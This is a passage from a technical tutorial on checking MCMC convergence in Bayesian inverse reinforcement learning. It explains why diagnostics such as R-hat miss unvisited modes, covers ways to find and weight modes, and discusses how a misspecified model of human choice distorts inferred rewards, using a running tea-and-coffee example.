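Vats and Knudson demonstrate this with an equal mixture of two normal distributions, one centred at 0 with variance 2 and the other at 10 with variance 0.5. They started five chains at the first peak and used small steps. After 4,100 steps, the chains met the convergence cutoff of 1.001625 but had not found the second peak. That cutoff corresponds to about 1,500 effective draws, enough to estimate an ordinary mean to within a twentieth of a standard deviation. With larger steps, the chains moved between the peaks often. Vats and Knudson conclude that choosing a sampler that explores well is essential before analysing its output.

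Roy used a distribution with two unknowns and six modes, and ran four chains for 30,000 steps. When two chains started at one mode and two at another, the trace plots showed the disagreement. When all four started at the same mode, R-hat for each unknown fell below 1.1 within 3,000 steps. The chains also passed two tests for change within a single chain, including Geweke's, which compares the mean of the first tenth of a chain with the mean of its last half. The four chains' density plots looked alike. But a check that uses the target density as well as the samples indicated that 88% of the distribution was missing from the samples.

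The only sign of a problem in the usual statistics was an ESS of 412 to 469 per chain, which is low for 30,000 draws. But a low ESS usually means that a chain is exploring slowly, and many analysts would just have run the chains longer.

Matsui Smola (2026), in *MCMC Can See Can't See*, repeated the demonstration with current standards. The target was an equal mixture of two round normal distributions in ten dimensions, with centres 16 standard deviations apart. Four chains started close to one centre, and each took 20,000 steps of the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), which follows the slope of the density with some added noise. Over 30 repetitions, the largest R-hat was 1.0023 and the smallest ESS was 4,858, so every repetition would have passed the thresholds that Vehtari and colleagues recommend. But by the calculation used for tea, the draws estimated the mean of each coordinate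 only about as well as 1.2 independent draws would. The valley between the two centres is about 31 deep in log density, shallower than the 42.6 between tea and coffee.

In all these experiments, the researchers deliberately put every chain in one mode. The results show that the checks can pass when the chains have missed most of a distribution, but not how often this happens in practice.

Matsui Smola explains the failure with an identity. Let $e_j$ be the difference between the distribution of chain $j$ and the true one, written as a vector, and let $\bar e$ be the average of these vectors. With both means taken over the chains,

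$$\text{mean of } \|e_j\|^2 \;=\; \|\bar e\|^2 \;+\; \text{mean of } \|e_j - \bar e\|^2$$

The left side is how wrong the chains are on average. The first term on the right is the error they share, and the second is how much they disagree. For the mean worth of tea, whose true value is 0, two chains at each peak give $4 = 0 + 4$ and four chains at the tea peak give $4 = 4 + 0$, so the individual chains are equally wrong in both cases. Comparing chains can reveal only their disagreement, however many chains there are.

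### Why no finite list of checks is enough

Matsui Smola proves that no finite list of checks can certify convergence, even under ideal conditions. In the theorem, each check compares the average of some quantity under the chain's current distribution with its average under the true posterior, and both averages are known exactly. In practice, analysts don't know the true averages, because those are what they are sampling to estimate.

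The proof treats each distribution as a vector in a space with infinitely many dimensions. A kernel, which is a function that scores the similarity of two points, defines the vectors. The theorem requires a bounded kernel that never gives two different distributions the same vector. Each check is then a direction $v_i$, and the chain passes $m$ checks if

$$\langle v_i, \delta\rangle = 0 \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, m$$

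where $\delta$ is the chain's vector minus the posterior's. A finite set of directions cannot fill the space, so there is always room for a $\delta$ at right angles to all of them.

Showing that a real chain can have such a $\delta$ takes more work, because not every vector corresponds to a distribution. The first kitchen example illustrates the construction with one check, on the mean of $t$. The posterior gives probability 0.11 to $t = 1$ and 0.89 to $t = 2$, so the mean is 1.89. A distribution that gives probabilities 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94 to $t = 0$, $1$ and $2$ has the same mean, so it passes the check exactly. But its probability that the person gets nothing from tea is 1 in 20, compared with 3 in 10 million under the posterior.

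The same trick works against any finite list of checks. The $m$ checks and the rule that probabilities add up to 1 impose $m + 1$ equations. Matsui Smola divides the space of possible values into $m + 2$ regions and shifts probability among them. This gives one more unknown than there are equations, so some nonzero shift satisfies them all.

A chain can have the correct mean at every step while its distribution is still wrong. One such chain either stays where it is at each step or, with a fixed probability, jumps to a fresh draw from the true posterior. If it starts from the distorted distribution, the distortion shrinks at every step but keeps the same shape. With a 10% chance of jumping, the probability that the tea is worthless is still about 1.7% after ten steps, although the mean has been exactly 1.89 throughout.

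Nobody would run this chain, because anyone who could draw from the true posterior would not need it. It also converges quickly. The theorem therefore shows that an unconverged chain can produce a perfect set of readings, but not whether ordinary samplers are likely to have errors that a sensible list of checks would miss.

The theorem also assumes that the posterior has a density over continuous values. When tea has only three possible values, two checks can determine the whole distribution. For example, if the mean is 1.89 and the probability of $t = 2$ is 0.89, the other two probabilities follow. PolicyWalk's grid of reward functions is also finite, so enough checks would in principle determine the posterior over it, but a grid of $10^{64}$ reward functions would need almost $10^{64}$ checks.

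A chain confined to the tea peak is a less contrived case. It gives exactly the right average for every quantity that stays the same when tea and coffee trade places, including the predicted chances of entering the kitchen and of refusing the tray. An analyst could check any number of these quantities without finding the error. Matsui Smola gives a similar example on a circle, where checking infinitely many cosine functions does not reveal an error shaped like a sine.

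Asmussen, Glynn and Thorisson proved an earlier result of this kind in 1992, showing that no method can detect convergence from a finite simulation for every chain in a broad class. Matsui Smola's version fixes the target and removes all random error from the readings. Running a chain for longer may well bring it closer to the posterior, but passing the checks still does not establish that it has converged. More elaborate statistics do not help if they combine finitely many averages, as a variance combines the averages of $x$ and $x^2$.

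### What extra checks can buy

Additional checks reduce how large a hidden error can be if the analyst can justify an assumption about the error's form. Matsui Smola assumes that little of the error lies in directions along which the posterior hardly varies. Under that assumption, the worst-case error left by the best $m$ checks shrinks as a power of $m$. In the test on a circle, this error was roughly proportional to $1/m$.

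The best checks depend on the posterior, which is unknown, but the analyst can get some guidance from the sampler. Some quantities settle much more slowly than others, and Matsui Smola proves that, late enough in a run, monitoring the slowest ones is nearly optimal. This supports a long-standing rule of thumb. In the tea and coffee example, the slowest quantity is which drink the person prefers. But analysts normally find the slow quantities from trial runs, and trial runs that stay at the tea peak give no sign that the sampled preference could change.

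We can also put an upper limit on the total error, measured by the length of $\delta$. With the kernels in these experiments, that length cannot exceed about 1.4. Matsui Smola tested the limits on regression problems built from five real datasets, where the true posterior was known. The limits held in all 500 repetitions for each dataset, and the simplest limit fell to 0.057.

That took 16,384 chains and 65,536 independent draws from the true posterior. An analyst who had those draws would not need the chains, and Matsui Smola notes that samples from a chain that has only passed its diagnostics cannot replace them. In a further set of tests, the allowance for random variation between chains was 2.44 with four chains, more than the largest possible error. Getting it below 0.10 would take over 2,300 chains.

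Without the allowances, the method is practical to run but unreliable. On five logistic regression problems, Matsui Smola ran 640 groups of 64 chains, stopping a group once the estimated limit on its error fell below 0.10. This happened in 637 groups. A separate estimate put the actual error above 0.10 in 198 of those groups and was inconclusive for another 136.

None of these experiments infers a reward function. The theorem covers any posterior with a density, so it applies to continuous rewards, but it doesn't show how often the problem arises in Bayesian IRL. For tea and coffee, the identity about shared error is more useful because it describes what happens when ordinary chains start in the same place.

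### Where the chains start

Vehtari and colleagues had given the natural defence of R-hat seven years earlier. They intend it for chains with widely spread starting points, and take a value near 1 as evidence that the results no longer depend on where a chain started. Four chains started from a single peak do not test that. They also say that their improved version "can be defeated too". On this view, a low R-hat is reassuring only to the extent that the starting points were diverse, though a high one still proves there is a problem.

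This defence is fair against the experiments with chains in one mode, since they all break the rule about starting points. In the tea-and-coffee example, chains started at random draws from the prior would probably end up at different peaks, and R-hat would then be far above 1.01. The defence is weaker when there are many unknowns. It is easy to spread the starting points widely along each reward separately, but the chains together must also start close enough to reach every important peak, and the chance of that depends on peaks the analyst may not know about.

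Other common advice works against spreading out the starting points. Roy suggests finding the highest peak by optimisation, where possible, and starting there, which avoids discarding the early part of a run. That is sensible for a posterior with one peak. In Bayesian IRL, an analyst could follow this advice by running Choi and Kim's search for the most probable reward function and starting every chain at the result. In the tea and coffee example, all the chains would then start at the same peak, and the checks would pass.

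Roy also recommends a single long run for the final results, since it may discover new regions. That works if the chain can cross the valleys between peaks in the time available. PolicyWalk would need tens of thousands of years to get from the tea peak to the coffee peak, so several short runs from different starting points would be far more informative than a long one. The short runs alone would not show how much probability each peak holds. *The MCMC convergence graph* (2026) proposes a diagnostic for posteriors with several peaks.

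### What papers on Bayesian IRL report

Bajgar and colleagues report R-hat values of at most 1.01 for ValueWalk and the Hamiltonian version of PolicyWalk, based on 1,000 samples with each method on the three-by-three grid. That roughly meets the modern standard. But an R-hat of 1.01 alone is compatible with about 50 effective draws per chain, of which only two or three would lie beyond each end of a 90% interval. The tail ESS would be more relevant to statements about credible intervals.

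The result on that grid still deserves some trust. Attraction to the goal and escape from the other tiles lie along a ridge in the posterior, so the main risk is slow exploration, which R-hat is good at detecting. The samples also agreed with PolicyWalk's. Both the R-hat and the agreement would be weak evidence if a deep valley divided the posterior.

The checks matter more because researchers use these samples to judge faster approximations. Bajgar and colleagues argue that measuring how far such approximations depart from the true posterior is one of the main reasons to keep MCMC methods, even though they take more computation. As in the test on 100 grids, reference samples that miss a mode can hide the same omission in an approximation. They can also make an approximation that has found the mode look wrong.

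A missed mode would also directly affect how an agent behaves. The agent that Bajgar and colleagues built from ValueWalk's samples takes the action with the highest median Q-value. If all the samples came from the tea peak, it would always serve tea, even though there is an even chance that the person dislikes tea.

Other papers rely on different evidence. Ramachandran and Amir compared their samples with the true posterior, a check that R-hat can't replace, though they did so for only two states. Katupilla and Lakshminath's two runs ended with different numbers of groups, the sort of disagreement that R-hat measures. Several runs with the same settings and different random starts would have helped to show whether the shorter of the two had stopped too early or settled in another mode.

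*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* describes a sampler that resembles Bayesian IRL but infers rewards from a single observed state. In early experiments it was slower and noisier than a gradient method that produced one estimate, so the researchers did not test it further. If "noisier" means that the estimated mean changed from run to run, the chains may have been too short or may have been settling in different modes. Running several chains for longer would help to tell these apart, because their estimates should converge if the chains were only too short but would stay different if they were in separate modes.

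R-hat would be a simple and decisive check on Michini and How's focused sampler. With the narrow setting, the rewards of states far from the demonstrations never change from their starting values. If the chains start with different values for those rewards, $W$ is zero but $V$ is not, so R-hat is infinite. If every chain starts with those rewards at zero, there is no variation within or between chains, and R-hat is zero divided by zero. Software may report this as a missing value, which is easy to overlook.

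## Searching for modes the chains have missed

An analyst has to search deliberately for regions that no chain has reached. The search can't guarantee that every mode has been found, but it can make a missed mode much less likely. It makes sense to start with the methods that need the least computation.

### Spread the starting points

Suppose a share $p$ of starting points leads a chain to a particular mode. If the analyst draws $k$ starting points independently, all the chains miss that mode with probability $(1-p)^k$. With $p = 0.1$ and four chains, the minimum that Vehtari and colleagues recommend, that probability is 66%. The analyst would need 29 chains to get it below 5%.

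The analyst doesn't know $p$, so the calculation is more useful in reverse, to bound the share of starting points a second mode could attract when all $k$ chains reach the same mode. At the 5% level, four chains rule out only a second mode with a share above 53%. With 29 chains the limit is about 10%, and with 100 it is about 3%.

In the tea and coffee example, half the starting points drawn from the prior lead to each peak. Four chains therefore all end at the same peak with probability 1/8, and eight chains with probability 1/128. But if the analyst had to infer ten separate pairs of tastes like this at once, four chains would miss one of the two peaks for at least one pair 74% of the time.

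The share $p$ depends on the size of the region of starting points that lead to the peak, so it can differ from the mode's posterior probability. A tall, narrow peak can hold half the posterior probability even if only one starting point in a thousand leads to it.

Finding peaks by running a whole chain from every starting point also takes a lot of computation. An optimiser only has to climb to a peak, so the analyst can run it from many more starting points. Kroenert, Wunderlich and colleagues (2023) did this in *Truncated Partial-Wave Analysis for η-photoproduction observables via Bayesian Statistics*. They were inferring the amplitudes that describe how photons produce eta mesons when they strike protons, and several sets of amplitudes fitted the measurements almost equally well. They ran an optimiser from a grid of starting points, merged the solutions that agreed to six digits, and started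 ten chains at each remaining solution. They then grouped the chains by the region each had sampled and calculated R-hat within each group.

Before searching, they fixed an overall phase that the measurements could not determine. Otherwise the solutions would have formed continuous ridges, and the optimiser would have had trouble converging. In Bayesian IRL, potential shaping would create similar ridges, but a Gaussian prior prevents them.

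Kroenert and colleagues state that their method assumes the optimiser has found every mode. A grid of starting points quickly becomes impractical as the number of parameters grows. Their main model had 15 unknown amplitude parameters, so even two points per axis would require 32,768 starts, and 64 unknown rewards would require about $2 \times 10^{19}$. When they tried a more detailed model at one energy, they found 43 modes and left that model for future work, partly because it needed so many chains. Even in the main model, one group of chains looked unconverged at four of the six energies. A few chains there had crossed the narrow improbable region between two modes.

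### Search one policy at a time

Bayesian IRL allows a more systematic search when the posterior has at most one mode among the reward functions that make a given policy optimal, as it does with a Gaussian prior on the rewards and a known $\beta$. The analyst can then list plausible policies for the choices nobody observed and, for each policy, find the highest point of the posterior among those reward functions.

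Each search is an easy optimisation problem, because the log-posterior has only one peak within a policy's region and an optimiser will climb to it from any starting point there. In an eight-by-eight grid with four moves per cell, 192 linear inequalities define the region, because the chosen move in each cell must be at least as good as the other three.

For tea and coffee, the analyst never saw which drink the person takes in the kitchen, so there are two policies to try:

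1. Assume the person takes tea, which means $t \ge c$. Entering is then worth $t - 1$, with no maximum in the formula, and the search ends at $t = 1.95$, $c = -1.56$.
2. Assume the person takes coffee, which means $c \ge t$. The search ends at $t = -1.56$, $c = 1.95$.
3. Check whether either point lies on the boundary $t = c$. Neither does, so both are real peaks.
4. Start at least two chains at each.

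The third step matters because a search can stop at a boundary even though the posterior is still rising on the other side. Suppose the analyst had seen the person accept the tray 20 times and had no record of them entering the kitchen. Both searches would end at the same boundary point, with each drink worth about 1.32, and the posterior would have a single mode there. If a search ends on a boundary in a larger problem, the analyst can remove the restriction and let the optimiser continue from there.

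The number of policies limits this approach. If demonstrations cover 25 states of an eight-by-eight grid, the other 39 allow $4^{39}$ policies, or about $3 \times 10^{23}$. An analyst can try only some of them, such as one for each cell the person might be heading towards, which takes 64 searches. The searches will miss any mode whose policy isn't tried. They could find the explanations "wants tea" and "wants coffee" but miss that a person enters the kitchen to feed the cat, if the model gives the cat no reward.

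### Let flatter chains do the crossing

Parallel tempering requires no list of explanations. It runs several chains at once, each on a differently flattened version of the posterior. A chain with power $\tau$ samples from

$$p_\tau(R) \propto p(R)\,p(D|R)^{\tau}$$

This is the posterior when $\tau = 1$ and the prior when $\tau = 0$. In the tea and coffee example, raising the likelihood to the power 1/4 has the same effect as replacing the 20 entries and 20 refusals with 5 of each. The depth of the valley in log density falls from 42.6 to 10.3. At a power of 1/20, equivalent to one entry and one refusal, the depth is about 1.9. The best crossing point is about one sixth as probable as the peaks, so a chain crosses easily.

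Draws from the flattened chains come from the wrong distribution, so the analyst can't simply add them to the sample. Instead, the algorithm regularly proposes that two neighbouring chains, $i$ and $j$, exchange their current reward functions. It accepts with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\ \left(\frac{p(D|R_j)}{p(D|R_i)}\right)^{\tau_i-\tau_j}\right\}$$

This is the Metropolis-Hastings rule applied to the pair of chains. The prior cancels because both chains use it in full.

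Suppose the posterior chain is at the tea peak, where the log-likelihood is −0.26, and the chain with power 1/4 is at $t = -1$ and $c = 1.6$, a coffee lover with a log-likelihood of −1.19. The algorithm accepts the exchange with probability $e^{0.75 \times (-0.93)}$, or about one half. If it does, the posterior chain continues from the coffee side without crossing the valley. The chain with power 1/4 may have received the coffee lover in an earlier exchange with the chain with power 1/20, which moves freely between the two sides.

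Each extra power adds another chain, which requires its own planning computations. The powers also have to be close together, because an exchange rarely succeeds if the two chains' current reward functions fit the data very differently. More data or more unknown rewards therefore usually require more chains.

Tempering fails most easily when a mode is narrow. Suppose there are 20 unknown rewards, the prior is nearly flat, and two Gaussian-shaped modes each hold half the posterior, but one is half as wide as the other in every direction. Raising the likelihood to the power 1/4 reduces the narrow mode's share relative to the wide one to $2^{-20 \times 0.75}$, or about 1 in 33,000. The flattened chain will then rarely visit the narrow mode or pass a reward function from it to the posterior chain. *The MCMC convergence graph* also warns that sophisticated samplers can leave well-separated modes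 unexplored. Flattening the likelihood also doesn't remove a valley that the prior creates.

It helps to record how often a reward function travels all the way from the prior chain to the posterior chain. A run in which this happens three times has had about three fresh chances of finding another mode, however many draws it contains.

### Sort the chains into groups

When chains start from many places, some of them will probably disagree. A high R-hat does not show whether they have divided cleanly between two modes or are all exploring badly. The convergence graph distinguishes these cases by linking each pair of chains whose R-hat, calculated for those two chains alone, is below a threshold (1.05 by default). Chains that are linked, directly or through other chains, form a group.

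They tested it on measurements of the painkiller remifentanil in 65 people. In their model, the drug moves between a central compartment of the body and two outer ones, at four unknown exchange rates. Swapping the two outer compartments leaves every predicted concentration the same, much as swapping tea and coffee leaves the person's observed choices the same. R-hat for the exchange rates was between 8 and 18. The graph divided the eight chains into a group of three and a group of five, and the two groups had the values for the outer compartments swapped. Within each group, no pair of chains had an R-hat above 1.01 for these rates. The chains had therefore sampled each mode well and differed only in which outer compartment was which.

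Each mode needs at least two chains. A chain on its own may have found a mode that no other chain reached, or may simply have failed to settle. With $M$ modes the analyst needs at least $2M$ chains, and usually many more. If $n$ chains each land in one of $M$ modes with equal probability, the expected number of isolated chains is

$$n\left(1-\frac{1}{M}\right)^{n-1}$$

With ten modes, an average of 2.7 out of 20 chains are isolated, compared with 0.3 out of 50. But each chain can also fail on its own. If the chance of that is 2%, at least one of 50 chains fails 64% of the time, so adding chains eventually creates new isolated ones.

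*The MCMC convergence graph* recommends increasing the number of chains and treating the result as reliable once the number of groups stops changing. But that number can level off while a mode is still missing. If a mode attracts 1% of starting points, there is a 61% chance that 50 chains all miss it, and the count may stay level well beyond 50 chains. The paper acknowledges that the graph can only reveal modes that at least one chain visits. If every chain is at the tea peak, the graph shows one fully connected group.

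In Bayesian IRL, slow chains on a single ridge can also look like separate modes in the graph. The analyst can avoid this by computing the graph from predicted choices instead of rewards. In the tea and coffee example, the predicted probability of taking tea in the kitchen is close to 1 in one group and close to 0 in the other. The predicted choices have to include some that nobody has observed, because all the modes that matter predict the observed choices well.

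### Use the height of the posterior

None of the comparisons between chains uses the product of prior and likelihood, which the analyst can calculate at any reward function. Roy and Dixit developed a test that uses it, which gave the 88% figure in Roy's six-mode example.

By Bayes' theorem, the denominator $p(D)$ is the same wherever we calculate it:

$$p(D) = \frac{p(D|R)\,p(R)}{p(R|D)}$$

The analyst can calculate the top of the fraction exactly and estimate the bottom from how densely the draws cluster around $R$. If the chain has explored only a region that holds a share $w$ of the posterior, its draws are $1/w$ times too dense there, and the fraction comes out as $w\,p(D)$. Dixit and Roy obtain their estimate from the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the smoothed draws and the posterior, which in effect averages this comparison over the draws. They then calculate $p(D)$ separately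 by numerical integration and report

$$T = \frac{|\hat p(D) - p(D)|}{p(D)}$$

If both calculations are accurate, $T$ is $1-w$, the share of the posterior that the chain has missed. Dixit and Roy treat a $T$ above 0.05 as a failure. For tea and coffee, numerical integration gives $p(D) \approx 0.073$, while a chain at the tea peak would give an estimate of about 0.037. $T$ is therefore 0.5, even though R-hat for four chains at that peak is 1.00.

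The test works because its integration covers regions the chain has never visited, but the number of evaluations this takes grows exponentially with the number of unknowns. With 100 points per unknown, the two rewards for tea and coffee require 10,000 evaluations, the nine rewards of a three-by-three grid require $10^{18}$, and 64 rewards require $10^{128}$. Roy says that the test cannot be used in high dimensions, where the smoothed density estimate is also unreliable. An analyst who can integrate the posterior numerically could also look at it directly and see both peaks. The test is therefore mainly useful for small practice problems that show how a sampler behaves before anyone uses it on a large one.

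Other tests compare the draws with the slope of the log-posterior, which requires no integration. Roy considers a measure of this kind by Gorham and Mackey promising because the unknown $p(D)$ doesn't affect the slope. But if a chain samples the tea side properly and never reaches the coffee side, its draws still match the slope everywhere it goes. Removing the coffee peak would multiply the density near the tea peak by the same factor at every point, leaving the slope of the log-posterior there unchanged. A slope-based test can therefore detect poor sampling within a mode in large problems, but it has almost no power to detect a mode on the far side of a deep valley.

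### Test the sampler on simulated people

The analyst can also test the whole procedure on people whose reward functions are known. This is simulation-based calibration:

1. Draw a reward function from the prior.
2. Simulate demonstrations from a person with that reward function, using the assumed Boltzmann model.
3. Run the sampler on the demonstrations, as if the reward function were unknown.
4. Record whether the true value of each reward falls in its 90% credible interval.
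5. Repeat for many simulated people.

If we draw a reward function from the prior and then simulate demonstrations from it, that reward function is an exact draw from the posterior given those demonstrations. A correct sampler's 90% intervals must therefore contain the true value 90% of the time on average, whatever the posterior's shape. ValueWalk's 89% coverage on 100 random grids is evidence of this kind.

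Suppose the analyst simulates people with tastes for tea and coffee, gives each person 20 chances to enter the kitchen and 20 offers of the tray, and runs a sampler that always stays at the first peak it reaches. About 23% of people drawn from the prior have reasons both to enter the kitchen and to refuse the tray, so their posteriors have two peaks. The sampler stays at the wrong peak for half of this group, so its intervals for the value of tea contain the truth for only about 45% of the group. If coverage is 90% for everyone else, overall coverage is about 80%. With 100 simulated people, the standard error is 3 percentage points, so a correct sampler would be unlikely to produce coverage that low.

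Each simulated person requires a full run of the sampler. At ValueWalk's speed on the grid with 144 states, 1,000 effective draws for each of 100 people would take about 21 hours.

Several faulty procedures can pass:

- A program that ignored the demonstrations and returned the prior would have exactly 90% coverage. The analyst should also check that the intervals become narrower as demonstrations accumulate.
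- A chain that starts at the true reward function will be in the right mode with the right probability, so it will pass even if it can never leave that mode. Simulated people need the same rule for choosing starting points as the real person, whose reward function nobody knows.
- Rare failures disappear in the average. If only 1% of simulated people had posteriors with two peaks, coverage would fall from 90% to 89.55%, and it would take about 18,000 people to put that two standard errors below 90%.

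The last of these is why good average coverage does not guarantee that one person's posterior is accurate, since the real person may be among the 1%. A better test is to keep only the simulated people who behaved as the real person did. In the tea and coffee example, about 70 in every 1,000 would enter all 20 times and refuse all 20 times. Their true reward functions are exact draws from the real person's posterior, and roughly half of these people would be coffee lovers, so the analyst would discover the missing mode without running a chain.

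This works because the data are simple. If the data were instead a sequence of 25 moves on a grid, there would be up to $4^{25}$ possible sequences, and almost no simulated person would match the observed one exactly. The analyst could accept approximate matches, such as people who reach the same place by a similar route, but the results would then be only suggestive.

### Weigh the modes

If the search finds two or more modes, the analyst needs the probability of each to combine them into one posterior. The number of chains in each mode is not a good guide to this probability. In the remifentanil example, each mode holds exactly half the posterior, because the two modes are mirror images and the exchange rates all have the same prior, but the chains split three to five. *The MCMC convergence graph* warns against reading such proportions as posterior weights, since they also depend on the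 starting points and the sampler.

The probability in a mode depends on its width as well as its height. Kroenert and colleagues assumed that solutions with higher posterior density were more probable, which is reasonable when the modes have similar widths. But a peak three times as high as another and half as wide in each of ten directions holds only 3/1,024 as much probability.

A quick correction is to treat each mode as a Gaussian, an approach known as the Laplace approximation. With $d$ unknown rewards, the weight of a mode with its peak at $\hat R$ is then proportional to

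$$p(D|\hat R)\,p(\hat R)\,\frac{(2\pi)^{d/2}}{\sqrt{\det H}}$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log-posterior at the peak, which is large when the peak is narrow. In the tea and coffee example, this makes each side about a quarter too small, because the peaks are lopsided. The errors are the same on both sides and cancel, but they wouldn't if the modes had different shapes.

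Importance sampling is more accurate when it works. The analyst fits a simple distribution $q_m$ to the chains in mode $m$, draws $N$ new reward functions $R_i$ from it, and calculates

$$\hat Z_m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p(D|R_i)\,p(R_i)}{q_m(R_i)}$$

counting only draws that fall within that mode. The weight of each mode is its $\hat Z_m$ divided by the sum over all the modes found. If $q_m$ fits poorly, a few draws dominate the average, and this becomes more likely with many unknowns. A related method called bridge sampling also uses the original draws from the chains and tolerates a worse fit. Parallel tempering gives the weights directly, as the share of time that the posterior chain spends in each mode, provided it has switched between them many times.

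The result can differ a lot from the share of chains that end up in each peak. Suppose the analyst learns that three in four people prefer tea to coffee, and makes the prior three times as high wherever $t > c$. The shapes of the two peaks stay the same, so the tea peak now holds 75% of the posterior. Chains that start from evenly spread points would still divide about equally between the peaks.

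*The MCMC convergence graph* suggests Bayesian stacking as a pragmatic alternative. Stacking weights the groups of chains to make their combined predictions as accurate as possible, not to estimate their posterior probabilities. The tea and coffee groups predict entries and refusals equally well, so predictive accuracy gives no reason to favor either, and knowing that three in four people prefer tea would not change the weights.

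These weights are relative to the modes the analyst has found. If an undiscovered third mode holds half the posterior, the estimated weights for tea and coffee are both twice what they should be, and the analyst cannot detect the error from the calculation.

When modes fit the data equally well, their weights come from the prior and the widths of the peaks, so it may be more productive to look for an observation that would separate them. Kroenert and colleagues did this with their competing solutions, which reproduced the existing measurements almost identically but predicted different curves for unmeasured quantities. They listed the most promising measurements for each of six energies, and one looked useful at all of them.

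## Testing the assumed model of human choice

An analyst who finds every mode and weights each one correctly has the right posterior under the assumed model of human choice. None of the checks so far tests that model, because even simulation-based calibration uses simulated people who choose according to it.

### A habit that looks like a taste

In this example, the person again enters the kitchen nine times in ten out of habit, but tea is now worth nothing to them. The analyst uses the original kitchen, with only tea, a penalty of 1 for entering and $\beta = 5$, and gives $t$ a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 2.

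A Boltzmann chooser enters 90% of the time if the worth of tea, $t$, satisfies $5(t-1) = \log 9$, which gives $t = 1.44$, although the true value is 0. After 100 evenings with 90 entries, the 90% credible interval for $t$ runs from 1.34 to 1.57. After 10,000 evenings at the same rate, it runs from 1.43 to 1.45.

Sampling does not cause this error, since the posterior has only one unknown and one peak. With unlimited data, a posterior concentrates on the reward functions whose predicted choices are closest to the person's real ones, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. At $t = 1.44$ that divergence is zero, so the model fits perfectly and checking the fit would not reveal that the estimate is poor.

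### Mistakes about actions, information and plans

Steinhardt and Evans, in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), describe three things an analyst can misunderstand about a person. The first is which actions the person can take, or which of their movements count as actions. If someone attacks a pilot and the pilot hits back by reflex, it is debatable whether the blow reveals anything about the pilot's values. The second is what the person knows. Someone who walks to a café that has already closed seems to enjoy the walk if the model assumes they knew it was closed. The third is the person's long-term plan, which may bring benefits only after the recording of their behavior ends.

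Steinhardt and Evans simulated a person, Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last one. The work has a utility of −1 for her, and finishing early is slightly better, so a perfectly rational person would do the task on the first day or never. They inferred the value she puts on finishing, together with the noise in her choices. After six days of delay, the model gave a very high probability that finishing was worth less to her than the effort. When she finally did the task, the estimate of its value jumped back almost to the prior mean, because the model now attributed her choices on all nine days to noise. A second model, which allowed for hyperbolic discounting (a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards), never gave a high probability that she didn't care about finishing.

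An analyst who stopped watching on day six would have had a confident wrong answer and no sign of trouble.

### How far a small error can move the reward

Every model of a person will be somewhat wrong. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred reward. They studied the single best-fitting set of reward parameters, which is also where a posterior concentrates when there is plenty of data.

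When actions are continuous, Hong and colleagues can construct, for any recorded data and any assumed model, a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true parameters are far from the inferred ones. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter $\theta$ sets whether low or high numbers are rewarding. The only recorded choice is 1, so the analyst infers that $\theta$ is near 1. But the person's $\theta$ is near 0, and they greatly overrate numbers in a range around 1 so narrow that their overall behaviour hardly differs from the model's. Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, since the bias has to fall exactly on the recorded actions.

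Their good case is a bound. Let $\pi^*$ be the person's real way of choosing, $\tilde\pi$ the assumed one, $\theta^*$ the true parameters and $\tilde\theta$ the inferred ones. Then

$$\mathbb E\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb E_s\big[D_{KL}(\pi^*(\cdot|s;\theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot|s;\theta^*))\big]$$

where $c$ is the least amount by which the log-probability of any choice curves downwards as the parameters change. With unlimited data, the reason is short. The assumed model predicts the person's choices best at $\tilde\theta$, and the curvature makes its average log-probability at least $\tfrac{c}{2}\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2$ lower at $\theta^*$. No model can predict better than the person's real probabilities do, so that drop cannot exceed the divergence on the right.

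Even when the bound holds, it can be too loose to be useful. For the person with the habit, the divergence at $t = 0$ is about 4.2. If the worth of tea can lie anywhere between 0 and 2, $c$ is only 0.17, because a Boltzmann chooser's choice is almost certain at either end of that range. The bound then allows an error of about 7, but the actual error is 1.44.

There is no bound for tea and coffee, because a likelihood with two separate peaks cannot curve downwards everywhere. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample, a three-by-three grid in which going up is best when a reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. They also assume that a unique set of parameters fits best, which rules out ridges. The guarantee therefore covers the posteriors that are easiest to sample.

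### Which errors the Boltzmann model tolerates

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) asked which wrong models still lead to the right answer. Suppose two reward functions count as equivalent if they rank all policies the same way. A wrong Boltzmann model then leads to the right answer only if every person behaves exactly like a Boltzmann chooser with a reward function equivalent to their own. The person with the habit fails this test, because they behave like a Boltzmann chooser with a taste for tea.

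This condition does not distinguish a slightly wrong reward function from a disastrous one. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) therefore replaces equivalence with a distance from 0 to 1, where 0 means that two reward functions rank all policies identically.

A wrong $\beta$ is harmless by this measure because it only rescales the rewards. Changing $\beta$ changed the answer a lot in the kitchen example because the analyst there fixes the cost of entering at 1, which prevents this rescaling. Suppose the true values are $t = 2$ and $\beta = 5$. An analyst who assumes $\beta = 1$ and leaves both rewards free could multiply them by 5, giving a cost of 5 and tea worth 10, and every decision would stay the same. With the cost fixed at 1, the same analyst must conclude that tea is worth 6, and would accept costs of up to 6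 to get the person tea that is worth only 2 to them.

Any error in the assumed discount factor, however small, can lead the analyst to infer rewards that don't fit the person's choices. Suppose the analyst sees a person enter a room and assumes $\gamma = 0.9$. A reward of 905 on entering, followed by a loss of 1,000 one step later, explains the choice, since $905 - 0.9 \times 1000 = 5$. But if the person's discount factor is really 0.91, those rewards would lead them to stay out, since $905 - 910 = -5$. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for small errors in the transition probabilities.

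These are worst cases over all possible reward functions, and they require large rewards that almost cancel. A normal prior with standard deviation 2 makes rewards near 1,000 practically impossible. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the set of reward functions might avoid the problem, as long as the set still includes the true one. Long delays are a more ordinary problem. A reward 50 steps away counts for 74% more at $\gamma = 0.91$ than at 0.9, regardless of the prior on the size of rewards.

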